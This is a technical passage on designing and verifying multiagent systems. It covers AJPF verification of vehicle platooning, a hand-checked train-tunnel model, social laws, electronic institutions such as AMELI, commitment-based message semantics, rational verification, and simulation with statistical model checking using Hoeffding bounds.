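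AJPF is slow. Dennis and colleagues tested it on two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares. An earlier project had translated the robots' program into the input language of Spin, a fast general-purpose model checker, which took 65 seconds to verify one property. AJPF took nine hours, even though it visited only about 24,000 states, compared with about 333,000 for Spin. Each AJPF step executes many Java instructions. In other tests, on auctions and on a manager that hands out tasks, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents.

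### The platooning study

Kamali and colleagues applied AJPF to vehicle platoons, in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle sends a request to the leader. The leader arranges a gap and then sends an agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually. The vehicle's agent then switches on automatic speed control, closes up to the vehicle in front, switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader. A Gwendolen program makes the decisions, and conventional control software handles the speed and steering.

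One of the properties they verified was that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes that the leader has agreed. In the notation used for the railway, this is roughly

G (goalJoin ∧ ¬B agreed) → G ¬changeLane.

Similar formulas cover the later steps. A vehicle never switches on automatic speed control if it never believes it has changed lane, and never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. Other properties concern progress. For example, a vehicle that asks to join and eventually gets the agreement will eventually begin to change lane.

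AJPF needs a substitute for the road and the other vehicles. Feeding the agent every combination of perceptions and messages was infeasible, so Kamali and colleagues wrote two small automata that produce only realistic combinations. They acknowledge that the agent is therefore unchecked against completely unanticipated input. The verification took about 20 minutes. The article's conclusion still gives 12 hours for some properties, a figure from the preprint, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016).

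AJPF had checked only a single vehicle's agent. It could not handle a whole platoon and has no clocks, so the researchers built a second model. They started from the graph of the agent's behaviour that AJPF's search had produced, which had 1,396 states. Removing the internal beliefs and intentions and merging states that then looked alike left 34 states, and adjustments by hand reduced these to 29. The researchers added durations, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change, and gave a platoon of one leader and three followers to Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. In less than three seconds, Uppaal confirmed that no vehicle receives an agreement before its gap is open and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

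Kamali and colleagues sketch a proof that the two results can be combined. The automata they gave to AJPF are the timed automata without the time limits, so they allow all the same runs and more. Any property that holds in all of these runs therefore also holds in the timed system. The agent's reasoning takes practically no time, so removing it does not affect the timing. The argument works because no requirement combines timing with the agent's reasoning, as "within five seconds the vehicle believes that it has the agreement" would. The weakest part of the argument is the adjustment by hand, because nothing checks automatically that the 29 states still match the program.

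Earlier researchers had also used refinement for platoons, with one formal language for the vehicle and another for the communication. They aimed to produce a correct model of a physical vehicle, whereas Kamali and colleagues checked the code that makes the decisions. The same code ran in their simulator and on small outdoor robots. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) reuses the agent program with minor changes and, because the verification is divided into parts, does not verify the earlier properties again. This is safe as long as the changes do not affect those properties.

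### Correct decisions from false beliefs

The safety properties that AJPF verified all concern the vehicle's beliefs. If a fault in the radio software makes a vehicle believe that the leader has agreed, it may move over where there is no gap without violating the formula. Similarly, a proof that the eastbound train enters only if it believes its light is green does not protect against a dirty camera that registers red as green. Such a proof shows that the agent decides correctly given its beliefs, but whether those beliefs are true depends on sensors, messages and the rest of the world.

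Kamali and colleagues ran into a related problem because every order to change lane succeeded in their first model of the environment. AJPF therefore never visited a state in which a lane change had failed, and did not reveal that the agent had no plans for handling such a failure. They found the omission when they ran the agent in a driving simulator, and then corrected both the model and the program.

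Their models leave a larger gap by assuming that no message is ever lost. A platoon is supposed to dissolve when communications fail, but the verified program contains no procedure for this because AJPF could not verify any property with the procedure included. This omission matters because passengers would want a proof that covers losing contact at speed.

### Working out the tunnel by hand

Designers who have no code yet, or too many agents for AJPF, can check a description of the whole system instead. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, are mainly interested in systems whose size varies, but they illustrate their definitions with a tunnel that is small enough to check on paper. Each train is outside, entering or in the tunnel. The controller has a single signal for all trains, green or red. At each step, every train acts at once:

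- A train outside can wait or approach. If it approaches, it moves to "entering" only if the signal is green and the other trains all wait.
- A train that is entering has to enter. This puts it in the tunnel and turns the signal red.
- A train in the tunnel can wait there or leave. If it leaves, it is outside again and the signal turns green.

Two trains and the signal have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of states. To find which of these can occur, we start with both trains outside and the signal green, try every combination of actions, and record each new combination of states. We then repeat this from the new combinations until a round produces no more.

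In the first round, one train can approach while the other waits, which gives two new states. If both approach, each prevents the other from moving and nothing changes. In the second round, the train that approached must enter the tunnel, and the signal turns red. The other train may try to approach, but it stays outside because the first train is not waiting. In the third round, the red signal prevents the train outside from moving. The train in the tunnel can stay, which changes nothing, or leave, which leads back to the start.

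| Round | Eastbound train | Westbound train | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | outside | outside | green |
| 1 | entering | outside | green |
| 1 | outside | entering | green |
| 2 | in the tunnel | outside | red |
| 2 | outside | in the tunnel | red |

Five of the 18 combinations are reachable, and none of them has both trains in the tunnel, so G ¬(eastIn ∧ westIn) holds in every run. A train in the tunnel also knows that the other is outside, as in van der Hoek and Wooldridge's railway.

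The same five states reveal two defects. First, if both trains approach at every step, they block each other forever. Second, a train that has the railway to itself can never enter. The formal definition lets a train move to "entering" only if the set of the other trains' actions is exactly {wait}, and when there are no other trains, this set is empty. This is presumably unintended, but it doesn't violate the rule that trains must not meet, since a lone train has no other train to meet.

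### State explosion and symbolic model checking

With n trains there are 2 × 3ⁿ combinations, which is 118,098 for 10 trains and about 7 billion for 20. This growth is called state explosion, and it is the main obstacle to checking whole systems. In the tunnel example, only 41 of the 7 billion combinations for 20 trains are reachable, because at most one train at a time can be anywhere but outside. But if trains outside can switch freely between being at a station and being on the open line, the number of reachable states rises to (n + 1) × 2ⁿ. That is 11,264 for 10 trains and about 22 million for 20, even though the model of each train is still very simple.

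Symbolic model checkers avoid listing the states one by one. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes one that handles formulas about time, knowledge and strategic ability. It stores a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. In each of the 41 reachable states for 20 trains, either the signal is green, the tunnel is empty and at most one train is entering, or the signal is red, exactly one train is in the tunnel and none is entering. A chart can test this by going through the trains in order, with separate branches only for the colour of the signal and for whether an earlier train was entering or in the tunnel. Each extra train triples the number of combinations but adds only a few boxes to the chart.

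MCMAS can carry out the same rounds as the hand calculation, but on whole sets of states. One operation on the diagrams gives every successor of every state found so far. When the set stops growing, the tool checks whether it contains a state with two trains in the tunnel. If a formula fails, MCMAS can produce a counterexample. The designer can also state fairness conditions, for instance that no train stays in the tunnel forever, and the tool then ignores runs that break them.

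Diagrams stay small only when the states follow a simple pattern and the questions come in a suitable order. Dennis and colleagues remark that for realistic systems the diagrams become huge too.

### The cost of checking what agents can force

Formulas with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ need a different calculation, because the tool has to determine whether a coalition has a strategy. For example, ⟨⟨east⟩⟩F eastIn means that the eastbound train can get into the tunnel whatever the westbound train does. The algorithm works backwards from the state in which the eastbound train is in the tunnel. It repeatedly adds every state in which that train has an action that leads to a state already collected, whatever the westbound train does. This adds the state in which the eastbound train is entering, but not the initial state, because there the westbound train can block the eastbound train by approaching at the same moment.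 No other state qualifies, so the calculation stops and the formula is false in the initial state. If the two trains form a coalition, the same procedure collects all five states, so together they can get the eastbound train into the tunnel from any state.

Every round adds at least one state or ends the calculation, so there are never more rounds than states. According to *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022), the problem is PTIME-complete when every agent can see the whole state, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. But the time is polynomial in the size of the explicit model, the full list of states and transitions, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

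The algorithm fails for agents that see only part of the state, because such an agent must make the same choice in all states it cannot tell apart. If the agents also have no memory, each has only finitely many possible strategies, so a computer can in principle try them all. Ferrando and Malvone place this problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

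If agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have observed, the verification problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model and formula. The agents' strategies must specify an action for each of infinitely many histories, and a useful clue may lie arbitrarily far back. Real agents usually have imperfect information and often need their memory, so there is no general method for the most realistic version of the problem. As a partial remedy, Ferrando and Malvone extract the parts of the model in which the agents do have perfect information, check those in advance, and monitor the rest while the system runs. The monitoring provides information only about the current run.

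### The labour of writing proofs

Model checking the tunnel for 20 trains does not verify it for 21. A mathematical proof can cover every fixed number of trains at once, and for the tunnel such a proof is short. Knowing that two trains are not in the tunnel together now is not enough to prove that they will not be there together after the next step, because the current state could be one where both are entering under a green signal. No run reaches that state, but the proof has to show why.

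The solution is to prove a stronger property, the description that the diagram encodes. This description is true at the start. If the signal is green and no train is entering, at most one can begin to enter, because a train can do so only if all the others wait. If one is entering, it goes into the tunnel, the signal turns red and no other train moves. If the signal is red, no train can approach, and the one in the tunnel either stays or leaves and turns the signal green. The description stays true after every step, so it always holds, and it rules out two trains being in the tunnel at once.

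Finding such a stronger statement is often the hard part, and it used to require an expert. Dennis and colleagues chose model checking in 2011 partly because theorem proving demanded deep mathematical knowledge, was only partly automatic and was often very expensive. Model checking also takes work. They spent about a week on one interpreter and two weeks on another to make AJPF work with two further agent languages. Every new application also needs a model of its environment.

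AI systems can now do much of the work of writing formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line. If AI systems can also find stronger statements like the one about the tunnel, proofs about multiagent systems should take much less effort to write, and the effort will be a poor reason not to write them.

Faster proofs do not make the specification or the model of the environment correct. Unlike a theorem in pure mathematics, both have to be checked against the real system. Kamali and colleagues' first model assumed that every lane change succeeds, so a faster prover would only have confirmed sooner that the agent works under that assumption. Kouvaros and colleagues' proof that their trains never meet holds for any number of trains, but a single train that waits outside a green signal forever also satisfies that specification.

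## What can a platform guarantee about agents it did not build?

A proof about a train's program requires the program or a faithful model of it. A railway that lets other companies run trains through its tunnel may have neither, because a company can keep its code secret and change it at any time. The railway's designer still controls the rules of the track and the platform that carries the trains' messages. If these are strong enough, some properties hold no matter what programs the trains run.

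### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gives the example of a planned building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, which different members of the department would program separately. The robots' paths would cross, and one robot might remove an object that another needed. A single programmer could not realistically control all the robots and rewrite their programs whenever one arrived or left. Robots that negotiated at every near-collision might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are restrictions that designers fix in advance and every programmer builds in. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a corridor, they never meet head-on and don't need to negotiate.

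They worked out such laws for an n by n grid. At each step a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point, and two robots collide if they are on the same point. Their first law, for robots without sensors, requires every robot to keep moving along one fixed loop that snakes through all the points. Since all the robots advance together, they never collide. But to reach the point just behind it, a robot has to go round almost the whole loop, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100 by 100 grid.

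The second law is for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarse network of one-way roads over the grid, with adjacent roads running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the roads for the block containing its destination. Inside the block it follows a prescribed pattern, which includes a long wait.

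Under this law no robots collide, and a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. Waiting robots can switch off their engines, so long trips use hardly any extra energy. Programmers can still decide where their robots go and in what order. The result assumes a large grid on which the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. The width of the blocks also depends on the number of robots, so the designer has to know roughly how many to expect.

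### What makes a law useful

A social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in every state where φ is true. A law could prevent collisions by forbidding all movement, so Shoham and Tennenholtz define useful laws in a way that excludes this. The designer chooses focal states, which an agent may need to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a legal plan that is certain to take it to the second, whatever the other agents do within the law.

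Suppose the tunnel has no lights and a train can pass through it in one step. The focal states are the places just before and just after the tunnel. Without any law, no plan is certain to work, since the other train may enter at the same moment. Under the law "never enter", a train has no plan for getting through. A useful law allows the eastbound train to enter only at even-numbered steps and the westbound train only at odd-numbered ones, and forbids both to stop inside. The plan "wait for your turn, enter, leave" then always works, and the railway needs no controller. Without the ban on stopping, the law would not be useful, because a train could legally stand in the tunnel forever.

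Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The search is hard because forbidding one action may make a second one reliable, but some agent may need the first action for a different trip.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify easier cases. The search takes polynomial time if an agent's state consists of a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. It also takes polynomial time if an agent has few possible moves in each state, there are few focal states, and the plans between them are short and always pass through the same states. Dropping any one of the conditions on focal states and plans makes the problem NP-complete again. Even then, a slow search may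 be acceptable because the designer has to solve the problem only once, before the system starts.

### Why would an agent obey?

These guarantees all depend on every programmer building the law into their agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, object that agents obey only because their designers made them obey, and that an agent might do better by breaking the law while everyone else keeps it. For instance, a freight train that sees no other train coming saves time by ignoring the timetable. Shoham and Tennenholtz had left open how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents.

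Zlotkin and Rosenschein want each agent to benefit from following the rules. They generally require a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. They consider this especially important in open systems, where newcomers bring their own goals and may bring new strategies. If the recommended behaviour is the best choice for each newcomer, it can persist even after every original agent has been replaced.

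Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, conceded that the theory of social laws had neglected this problem. A stable social law guarantees each agent a certain payoff and gives it no incentive to break the law while the others obey it. The agents are cautious, meaning that they judge each action by its worst possible outcome. They may obey a law that leaves them several options even where they would break any rule that prescribed a single action for each. This is because a deviation that gains against one of the other agent's legal actions may lose against another, and a cautious agent considers only the loss.

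However, some encounters have no stable law, and finding one when it exists is intractable in general. Designers therefore cannot count on finding rules that outside agents will follow out of self-interest, and may need a platform that enforces its rules.

### Electronic institutions

d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, take the Spanish fish market as a model for such a platform. Buyers register, sellers deliver their fish, an auctioneer runs the auction by strict rules, and everyone settles up afterwards. The market works without anyone knowing how a buyer decides what to bid. An electronic institution is a software version of such an organisation. For the tunnel, a designer could build one as follows:

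1. List the roles, here "train" and "controller". The rules refer only to roles, so any company's train can take part.
2. Divide the activity into scenes, such as registration, crossing and payment, and specify how each role may move between them. A train then cannot reach the crossing without registering.
3. Draw a graph for each scene. Its nodes are the stages of a conversation. An arrow from one stage to the next stands for a message that a certain role may send, perhaps under a condition, or for a time limit after which the scene moves on by itself.
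4. Give each agent that joins a gatekeeper, called a governor, and let the agent communicate only with its governor.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents a platform that can run any institution specified in this way. When an agent tries to send a message, its governor forwards the request to a scene manager, a program that tracks the current stage. The scene manager looks for an arrow that allows the message at this stage and checks any condition attached to it. If the message is valid, the scene moves to the next stage and the recipients' governors pass the message on. If not, the governor tells the sender that the attempt has failed. In a demonstration with an auction, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the bid, as it would have whether the cause was a programming error or bad intent.

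A designer can check the rules before any agent joins. d'Inverno and colleagues require that any role that can enter a scene can also reach a stage where it may leave. In their auction example, the auctioneer and the buyers may all leave at the end. They also show a faulty version that gives only the buyers an exit, which would trap the auctioneer. Since the check uses only the graph, its result holds for all agents. But it shows only that a way out exists, and an agent can still hold up a scene by not sending the message that leads there. Time limits help. If a green light at the tunnel expires after a minute, a westbound train that hasn't entered by then loses its turn, and the controller can let the eastbound train go.

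In the fish market, controlling the messages is nearly enough to control the trade, because a buyer commits to a purchase by announcing it. But a governor that rejects a train's "entering" message does not keep the train out of the tunnel unless the governor also controls the brakes. Agents may also be able to avoid the platform. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* that central control over all the agents on the Web is impossible. Two traders whose deal breaks an auction's rules could conclude it by email.

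### Blocking an act or punishing it

AMELI can block a forbidden bid, but it cannot make a buyer pay. When a buyer accepts an offer, the buyer's governor records an obligation to pay and deletes the record once the buyer has paid. Until then, the governor can only inform the buyer of the debt. A platform that cannot or should not prevent a breach has to detect it and respond, for example with a fine.

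If the platform blocks forbidden acts, the rule G ¬(eastIn ∧ westIn) can hold in every run, whatever programs drive the trains. The designer only has to show that the platform never lets both trains into the tunnel at once, that the brakes work, and that there is no other way in. It is harder to guarantee that something will eventually happen, because blocking an agent does not make it act, and a time limit cannot move a train that has stopped in the tunnel.

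If the platform only punishes, a train can pass a red light and the tunnel rule can fail. The designer may still be able to guarantee

G (eastViolates → F eastFined),

provided that the platform detects every violation and can collect the fine, for instance from a deposit. d'Inverno and colleagues note that the consequences can follow automatically when the platform observes all violations. When it observes only some, the system needs explicit means of enforcement, such as agents that police the others, and possibly procedures for assigning blame and repairing the damage. The formula above then holds only for the violations that someone detects.

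Whether the fine keeps the trains apart depends on the companies that own them. Suppose that passing a red light saves a company 500 euros and that the platform catches one offender in ten. A company that cares only about its average profit will stop at red only if the fine is above 5,000 euros. A company on the verge of bankruptcy may ignore any fine. And a fine imposed after a collision is too late to prevent it.

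d'Inverno and colleagues report three arguments for letting agents break norms all the same. Human legal systems work this way, and multiagent systems may have to take over some of their functions. An agent can sometimes serve the common goal better by breaking a norm. And autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot choose to disobey. The last argument seems weak, because a train with locked brakes can still decide where to go and what to carry. The second is more serious. If a fire is approaching a train that is waiting at a red light and the tunnel is clear, the train ought to go. A designer who locks the brakes has to foresee such cases or let a human dispatcher release them. For a collision, which nobody can undo, blocking with an emergency override is probably still the better choice. Fines are more suitable for late payments.

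### Messages whose meaning nobody could check

To punish a breach, the platform needs evidence of it. For messages, what counts as evidence depends on what the message means, and this caused trouble for the early standards. In the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) proposed a common language for agents from different makers. It based the language on France Télécom's Arcol, which defined messages by the sender's mental state. In Arcol, an agent may inform another of something only if the sender believes it, believes that the receiver does not, and intends to make the receiver believe it.

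Suppose a train sends the message "I have left the tunnel" while its last wagons are still inside. Under a definition of this kind, the train was sincere if it believed the message, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. If the train's program is written in Gwendolen and its owner hands over the code, AJPF can check whether the train held that belief. Observers without this access cannot tell whether the train complied.

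The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this criticism in 1998. He pointed out that most practical agents have no part of their memory labelled "beliefs". Even if two agents had identical lists of beliefs, the rest of their programs could make them act so differently that nobody could be sure they believed the same things. Since nobody could test for compliance, a designer might as well add a comment to the code declaring it correct. Singh also thought the conditions were unsuitable for commerce, where nobody can take sincerity for granted. They even ruled out closing a negotiation with "Okay, so the price is $5", because the other side already believes that is the price.

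Singh instead defined messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction house, a bidder owes the price even if they never intended to pay. Similarly, a program that quotes a price would be committed to honouring it if the buyer accepts in time, whatever the program believed when it sent the quote. Anyone with a record of the messages and payments can check whether the seller kept the commitment, without seeing the seller's code. Singh (1999) developed this approach into a semantics for messages, with social commitments expressed in temporal logic.

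At the tunnel, the message "I have left" could commit the train's owner to the tunnel being clear. A sensor on the track could then prove a breach, without anyone having to find out whether the train had lied or made a mistake. Promises about the future need a deadline, because no finite record can show that a train has broken a promise to leave "eventually". Public commitments make breaches visible but do not prevent them, so the designer gets at most the guarantees that punishment can provide.

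AMELI's agents and governors exchange messages in FIPA's format, but the platform checks only whether the rules allow a message at that stage, not whether the sender believes it. Kampik and colleagues observed that by 2022 the FIPA standard had received little attention for some years.

### Verifying what rational agents will do

When a platform can only punish agents, its designer has to predict how they will respond to the penalties. Rational verification makes such predictions precise. Unlike ordinary model checking, it considers only the runs that result when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. The designer supplies a model, a goal for each agent and a property, and an algorithm determines whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them.

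Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, have a simple game that shows why the difference between "some" and "all" matters. Two cars reach a junction at the same moment, and each can go or stop. The left car's payoff comes first:

| | Right car goes | Right car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Left car goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.7 |
| **Left car stops** | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

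If both cars go, they collide, and either would have done better to stop. If both stop, either would have done better to go. So without randomness, the only equilibria are the two in which exactly one car goes. If drivers can also choose at random, there is a third, in which each goes with probability 0.3. Going then yields 0.7 on average, the same as stopping, so neither driver can gain by changing. The cars collide in 9 per cent of such encounters, so "no collision" holds in some equilibria but not all. A rule that the left car gives way selects one of the safe equilibria, and neither driver gains by breaking it while the other obeys.

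In systems that run for a long time, the goals are usually temporal formulas. In the tunnel without lights or laws, for example, each train's only goal is to get through, written F eastThrough for one and F westThrough for the other. A crash blocks the tunnel for good. In one equilibrium, the eastbound train goes first and the westbound train waits until it is out. In another, both enter at once and crash. This is an equilibrium if each train is programmed to stay in the tunnel forever whenever it enters alone. If either train waited, the other would then block the tunnel, so neither can gain by changing only its own program.

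The second equilibrium is absurd, since a train that is alone in the tunnel would do better to leave. Perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion that Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe, rules out this crash because it requires each strategy to remain the best choice in every situation that could arise. How a system is judged can therefore depend on which kind of equilibrium the designer chooses.

Rational verification also takes a lot of computation. If the goals and the property are LTL formulas, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the formulas. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Ordinary LTL model checking is only PSPACE-complete. The extra difficulty comes from cases like the crash, where an agent misses its goal. The algorithm then has to work out whether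 the others' strategies could keep the agent from its goal however it changed its own strategy, and deciding this can by itself take doubly exponential time.

The designer must also know the agents' goals. Ågotnes (2012), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, notes that a designer who wants a law that is in everyone's interest to follow needs a model of everyone's preferences. Programs written by outsiders may reveal little about their preferences. Zlotkin and Rosenschein observe that two drivers at an intersection can tell from the lanes where the other wants to go, but not how much it matters to them. They consider asking agents to declare what their goals are worth, but then the agents may have a reason to lie. They compare a strict scheme with a tolerant one and find the strict one more stable but less efficient.

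A mistake about preferences can reverse the result. Suppose both drivers at the junction are so late that stopping is worth −1 instead of 0.7. Each driver then does better by going, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is a collision. A proof based on the original table would not apply to these drivers, but a barrier that blocked one of the cars would prevent the collision even if nobody knew how late they were.

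## How is a multiagent system designed by simulation, and what do the runs show?

The average wait at a junction depends on how many cars arrive, when they arrive and how their drivers react to one another. A barrier can't keep that wait short, though it can keep two cars apart whatever their drivers want. To design for a quantity like the average wait, a designer usually writes a model, runs it many times and measures the result.

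### Behaviour that has no short formula

Sometimes a formula is enough. Suppose that trains reach the tunnel independently of one another at an average rate of λ per minute, that each occupies it for exactly s minutes, and that the controller serves them in order of arrival. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait as

λs² / (2(1 − λs)).

We can calculate without a simulation that, if a crossing takes four minutes, the average wait is 80 seconds with six trains an hour and eight minutes with twelve.

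The formula no longer applies once the agents react to one another. If drivers who waited a long time yesterday set off earlier today, the arrivals are not independent, and each driver's choice changes the waits the others react to tomorrow. Patterns that arise from many such local interactions, and that nobody programmed into any single agent, are called emergent. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, thinks there is probably no way to work out the consequences of so many interactions in detail. A modeller can still hope to find out what kinds of pattern will appear.

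Even tiny systems can be hard to predict. In a row of cells that are each on or off, a rule can set each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. According to Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence*, about 2 to 5 per cent of them produce really complex behaviour. Fromm also compares complex systems to the weather, which forecasters can predict well for tomorrow and roughly for a season, but poorly in between. A simulation of a busy railway may likewise show what a typical Monday looks like without predicting which train will be waiting at three o'clock on a particular Monday.

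Fromm knows of no formal method for deriving the rules that would produce a desired pattern. Like Edmonds and Bryson, Fromm instead recommends hypotheses, experiments and stepwise revision.

### From a measure to a revised rule

The designer first chooses a measure, the number used to compare designs. For the tunnel, using only the average wait is risky because it can hide a very long one. If 99 trains wait one minute each and one train waits five hours, the average is just under four minutes. The designer should also record the longest wait and count the runs in which both trains are ever in the tunnel at the same time.

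Next, the designer writes the agents' rules. The controller's rule is the design, so the designer writes it out in full, perhaps in two versions. One version serves trains in order of arrival, while the other lets up to three trains follow each other in the same direction before the lights change. The trains' rules are assumptions about other people's behaviour, and the designer may have to use a probability that a driver hesitates at a green light instead of modelling the causes.

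The model also has parameters, such as the number of trains per hour and the crossing time. The designer gives each a range wide enough to include bad days, say six to twelve trains and three to five minutes, and runs both controllers at many settings. The designer also uses many random seeds, because in any single run the arrivals may happen to be conveniently spaced. Giving both controllers the same seeds helps, because they then face the same arrivals and differences in the waits come from the rules.

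After comparing the results, the designer revises the rule and runs everything again. The final estimate needs fresh seeds, since the chosen rule may have done best partly by luck. The queueing formula can be used to check the program. With independent arrivals, six trains an hour, four-minute crossings and service in order of arrival, the simulated wait should be close to 80 seconds. If it isn't, the program probably has a bug.

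### Agents that sort

In *Designing self-organising environments with agents and artefacts*, Gardelli, Viroli and colleagues (2008) applied this procedure to software that sorts data items mixed up by other programs. Several stores hold items of different kinds, and programs that the designer doesn't control keep adding, removing and moving them. Items are easier to find when each store holds only one kind, so each store has an agent that sorts items to try to achieve this. Nobody decides in advance which kind goes in which store.

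The idea came from ants, which sort their brood by picking items up where similar ones are rare and dropping them where similar ones are common. Gardelli and colleagues adapted this into a rule that each sorting agent repeats:

1. Choose another store at random.
2. Draw one item at random from your own store and one from the other store, and note their kinds.
3. If the kinds differ, take an item of the other store's kind from your own store, if there is one, and send it there.

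The simulations use entropy to measure how mixed a store is. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of four kinds in a store, its entropy is −Σ pₖ log₄ pₖ. An equal mixture of all four kinds has entropy 1, an equal mixture of two kinds has 0.5, and a single kind has 0. In the first simulations, four stores began with 25 items of each kind. After about 3,000 attempted moves, the entropy of every store had fallen to zero. Runs with other numbers of items and stores looked similar, and the rule seemed to work from any starting point.

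More thorough simulations showed that it did not. One run ended with all 100 items of kind 1 in the first store, 69 items of kind 2 in the second, the other 31 in the third, and all the items of kinds 3 and 4 in the fourth. No item can move from this state. The agents in the second and third stores compare their items, find the same kind and do nothing. The agent in the fourth store may find that the first store collects kind 1, but it has no item of kind 1 to send. This state is easy to recognize as permanent, but the designers had not thought of it until a run ended there.

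Gardelli and colleagues revised the rule by adding dummy items, called noise. Each store starts with one dummy. An agent that draws the same kind from both stores adds a dummy to its own store, and one that makes an ordinary move removes a dummy. If an agent draws a real item at home and a dummy from the other store, it sends an item of its own kind there. The fourth store can therefore send items of kind 3 to the third store, which was impossible before. Dummies build up when the system is stuck and disappear once it is moving again. In further simulations, the system always escaped from the stuck states and sorted completely, though slightly more slowly. They don't report how many runs they did, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

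They then had other programs move 400 sorted items at random, at varying rates. The agents kept the stores at least partly sorted up to a certain rate, above which the disorder grew. The researchers put this limit at one disturbance for every two sorting attempts. They say only simulation could reveal the figure, which a later designer can use to decide how much computing power the sorting needs.

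Two of their warnings apply to any such project. The first is that tuning can produce parameter values that the real system cannot achieve. For example, agents that sort faster may take computing time from the stores they are sorting. The second is that a simulation shows only some of the possible runs, so critical systems may need formal analysis as well.

### How many runs are enough?

De Wolf, Samaey and Holvoet (2005) held that simple simulations don't convincingly support a guarantee about a self-organising system, but they also considered formal proofs infeasible. They proposed "equation-free" analysis, which uses short bursts of simulation in place of the equation for the system-level measure that a numerical algorithm would normally need. For example, to find the traffic level at which the queue at the tunnel starts to grow without limit, the algorithm could start the model with a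 queue of a certain length, run it briefly, check whether the queue has grown, and use the result to choose the next trial.

Statistical model checking addresses the same worry by giving the result a margin of error. The designer writes the property as a temporal formula, runs the model n times with independent random choices, and checks the formula on every run. The share of runs that satisfy it, p̂, estimates the true probability p. Because simulated runs have to end, the formula needs a time limit, as in "the trains are never both inside during the first 24 hours".

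Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Suppose the designer will accept a chance δ of such an error. It is then enough that 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Dividing by 2, taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 40 is about 3.689, the designer needs 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Allowing an error of up to 0.1 reduces this to 185. The formula does not include the number of agents or states, so a railway with 20 trains needs no more runs than one with two, although each run takes longer. This is the main advantage over model checking, which can become impossible when there are too many states.

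Comparing many designs requires more runs per design, because each comparison is another chance of a misleading result. A designer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the estimates for 20 designs are all within 0.01 can divide δ by 20, which means about 33,400 runs per design.

### A swarm that ran out of energy

Herd, Miles and colleagues (in *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Baldoni, Baresi and Dastani, 2015) apply statistical model checking to 100 simulated robots that collect food on a grid of 10,000 cells. Each robot searches, grabs food, carries it to the nest, and rests. Everything it does uses energy, and delivering food provides some. They check whether the swarm's total energy stays at or above zero for 1,000 steps. With the first set of parameters, it falls below zero in all 100 runs.

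To find out why, Herd and colleagues cut the runs into fragments. Single states show how much time robots spend on each activity, and pairs of successive states show how often they change from one activity to another. Increasing the robots' range of vision from two cells to five raised a searching robot's chance of starting to grab food at the next step from 13 to 84 per cent, but the swarm still ran out of energy every time. Robots with the widest vision spent 31 per cent of their time grabbing food and 31 per cent resting, so the researchers tried shortening each activity from five steps to one. Shortening the rests did not help, but shortening the grabbing kept the swarm's energy positive in all 100 runs.

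By Hoeffding's formula, 100 runs give a margin of about 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence. That is easily enough to distinguish a design that always fails from one that always succeeds, but less adequate for the finding that an individual robot has about a 78 per cent chance of never running out of energy. If each run contributed one randomly chosen robot, the true figure could be anywhere between 64 and 92 per cent. The many fragments within a run do not reduce this margin much, because they share the same history and so are not independent. The successful design also still needs a real gripper that can do in one step what used to take five.

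### Three thousand runs without a failure

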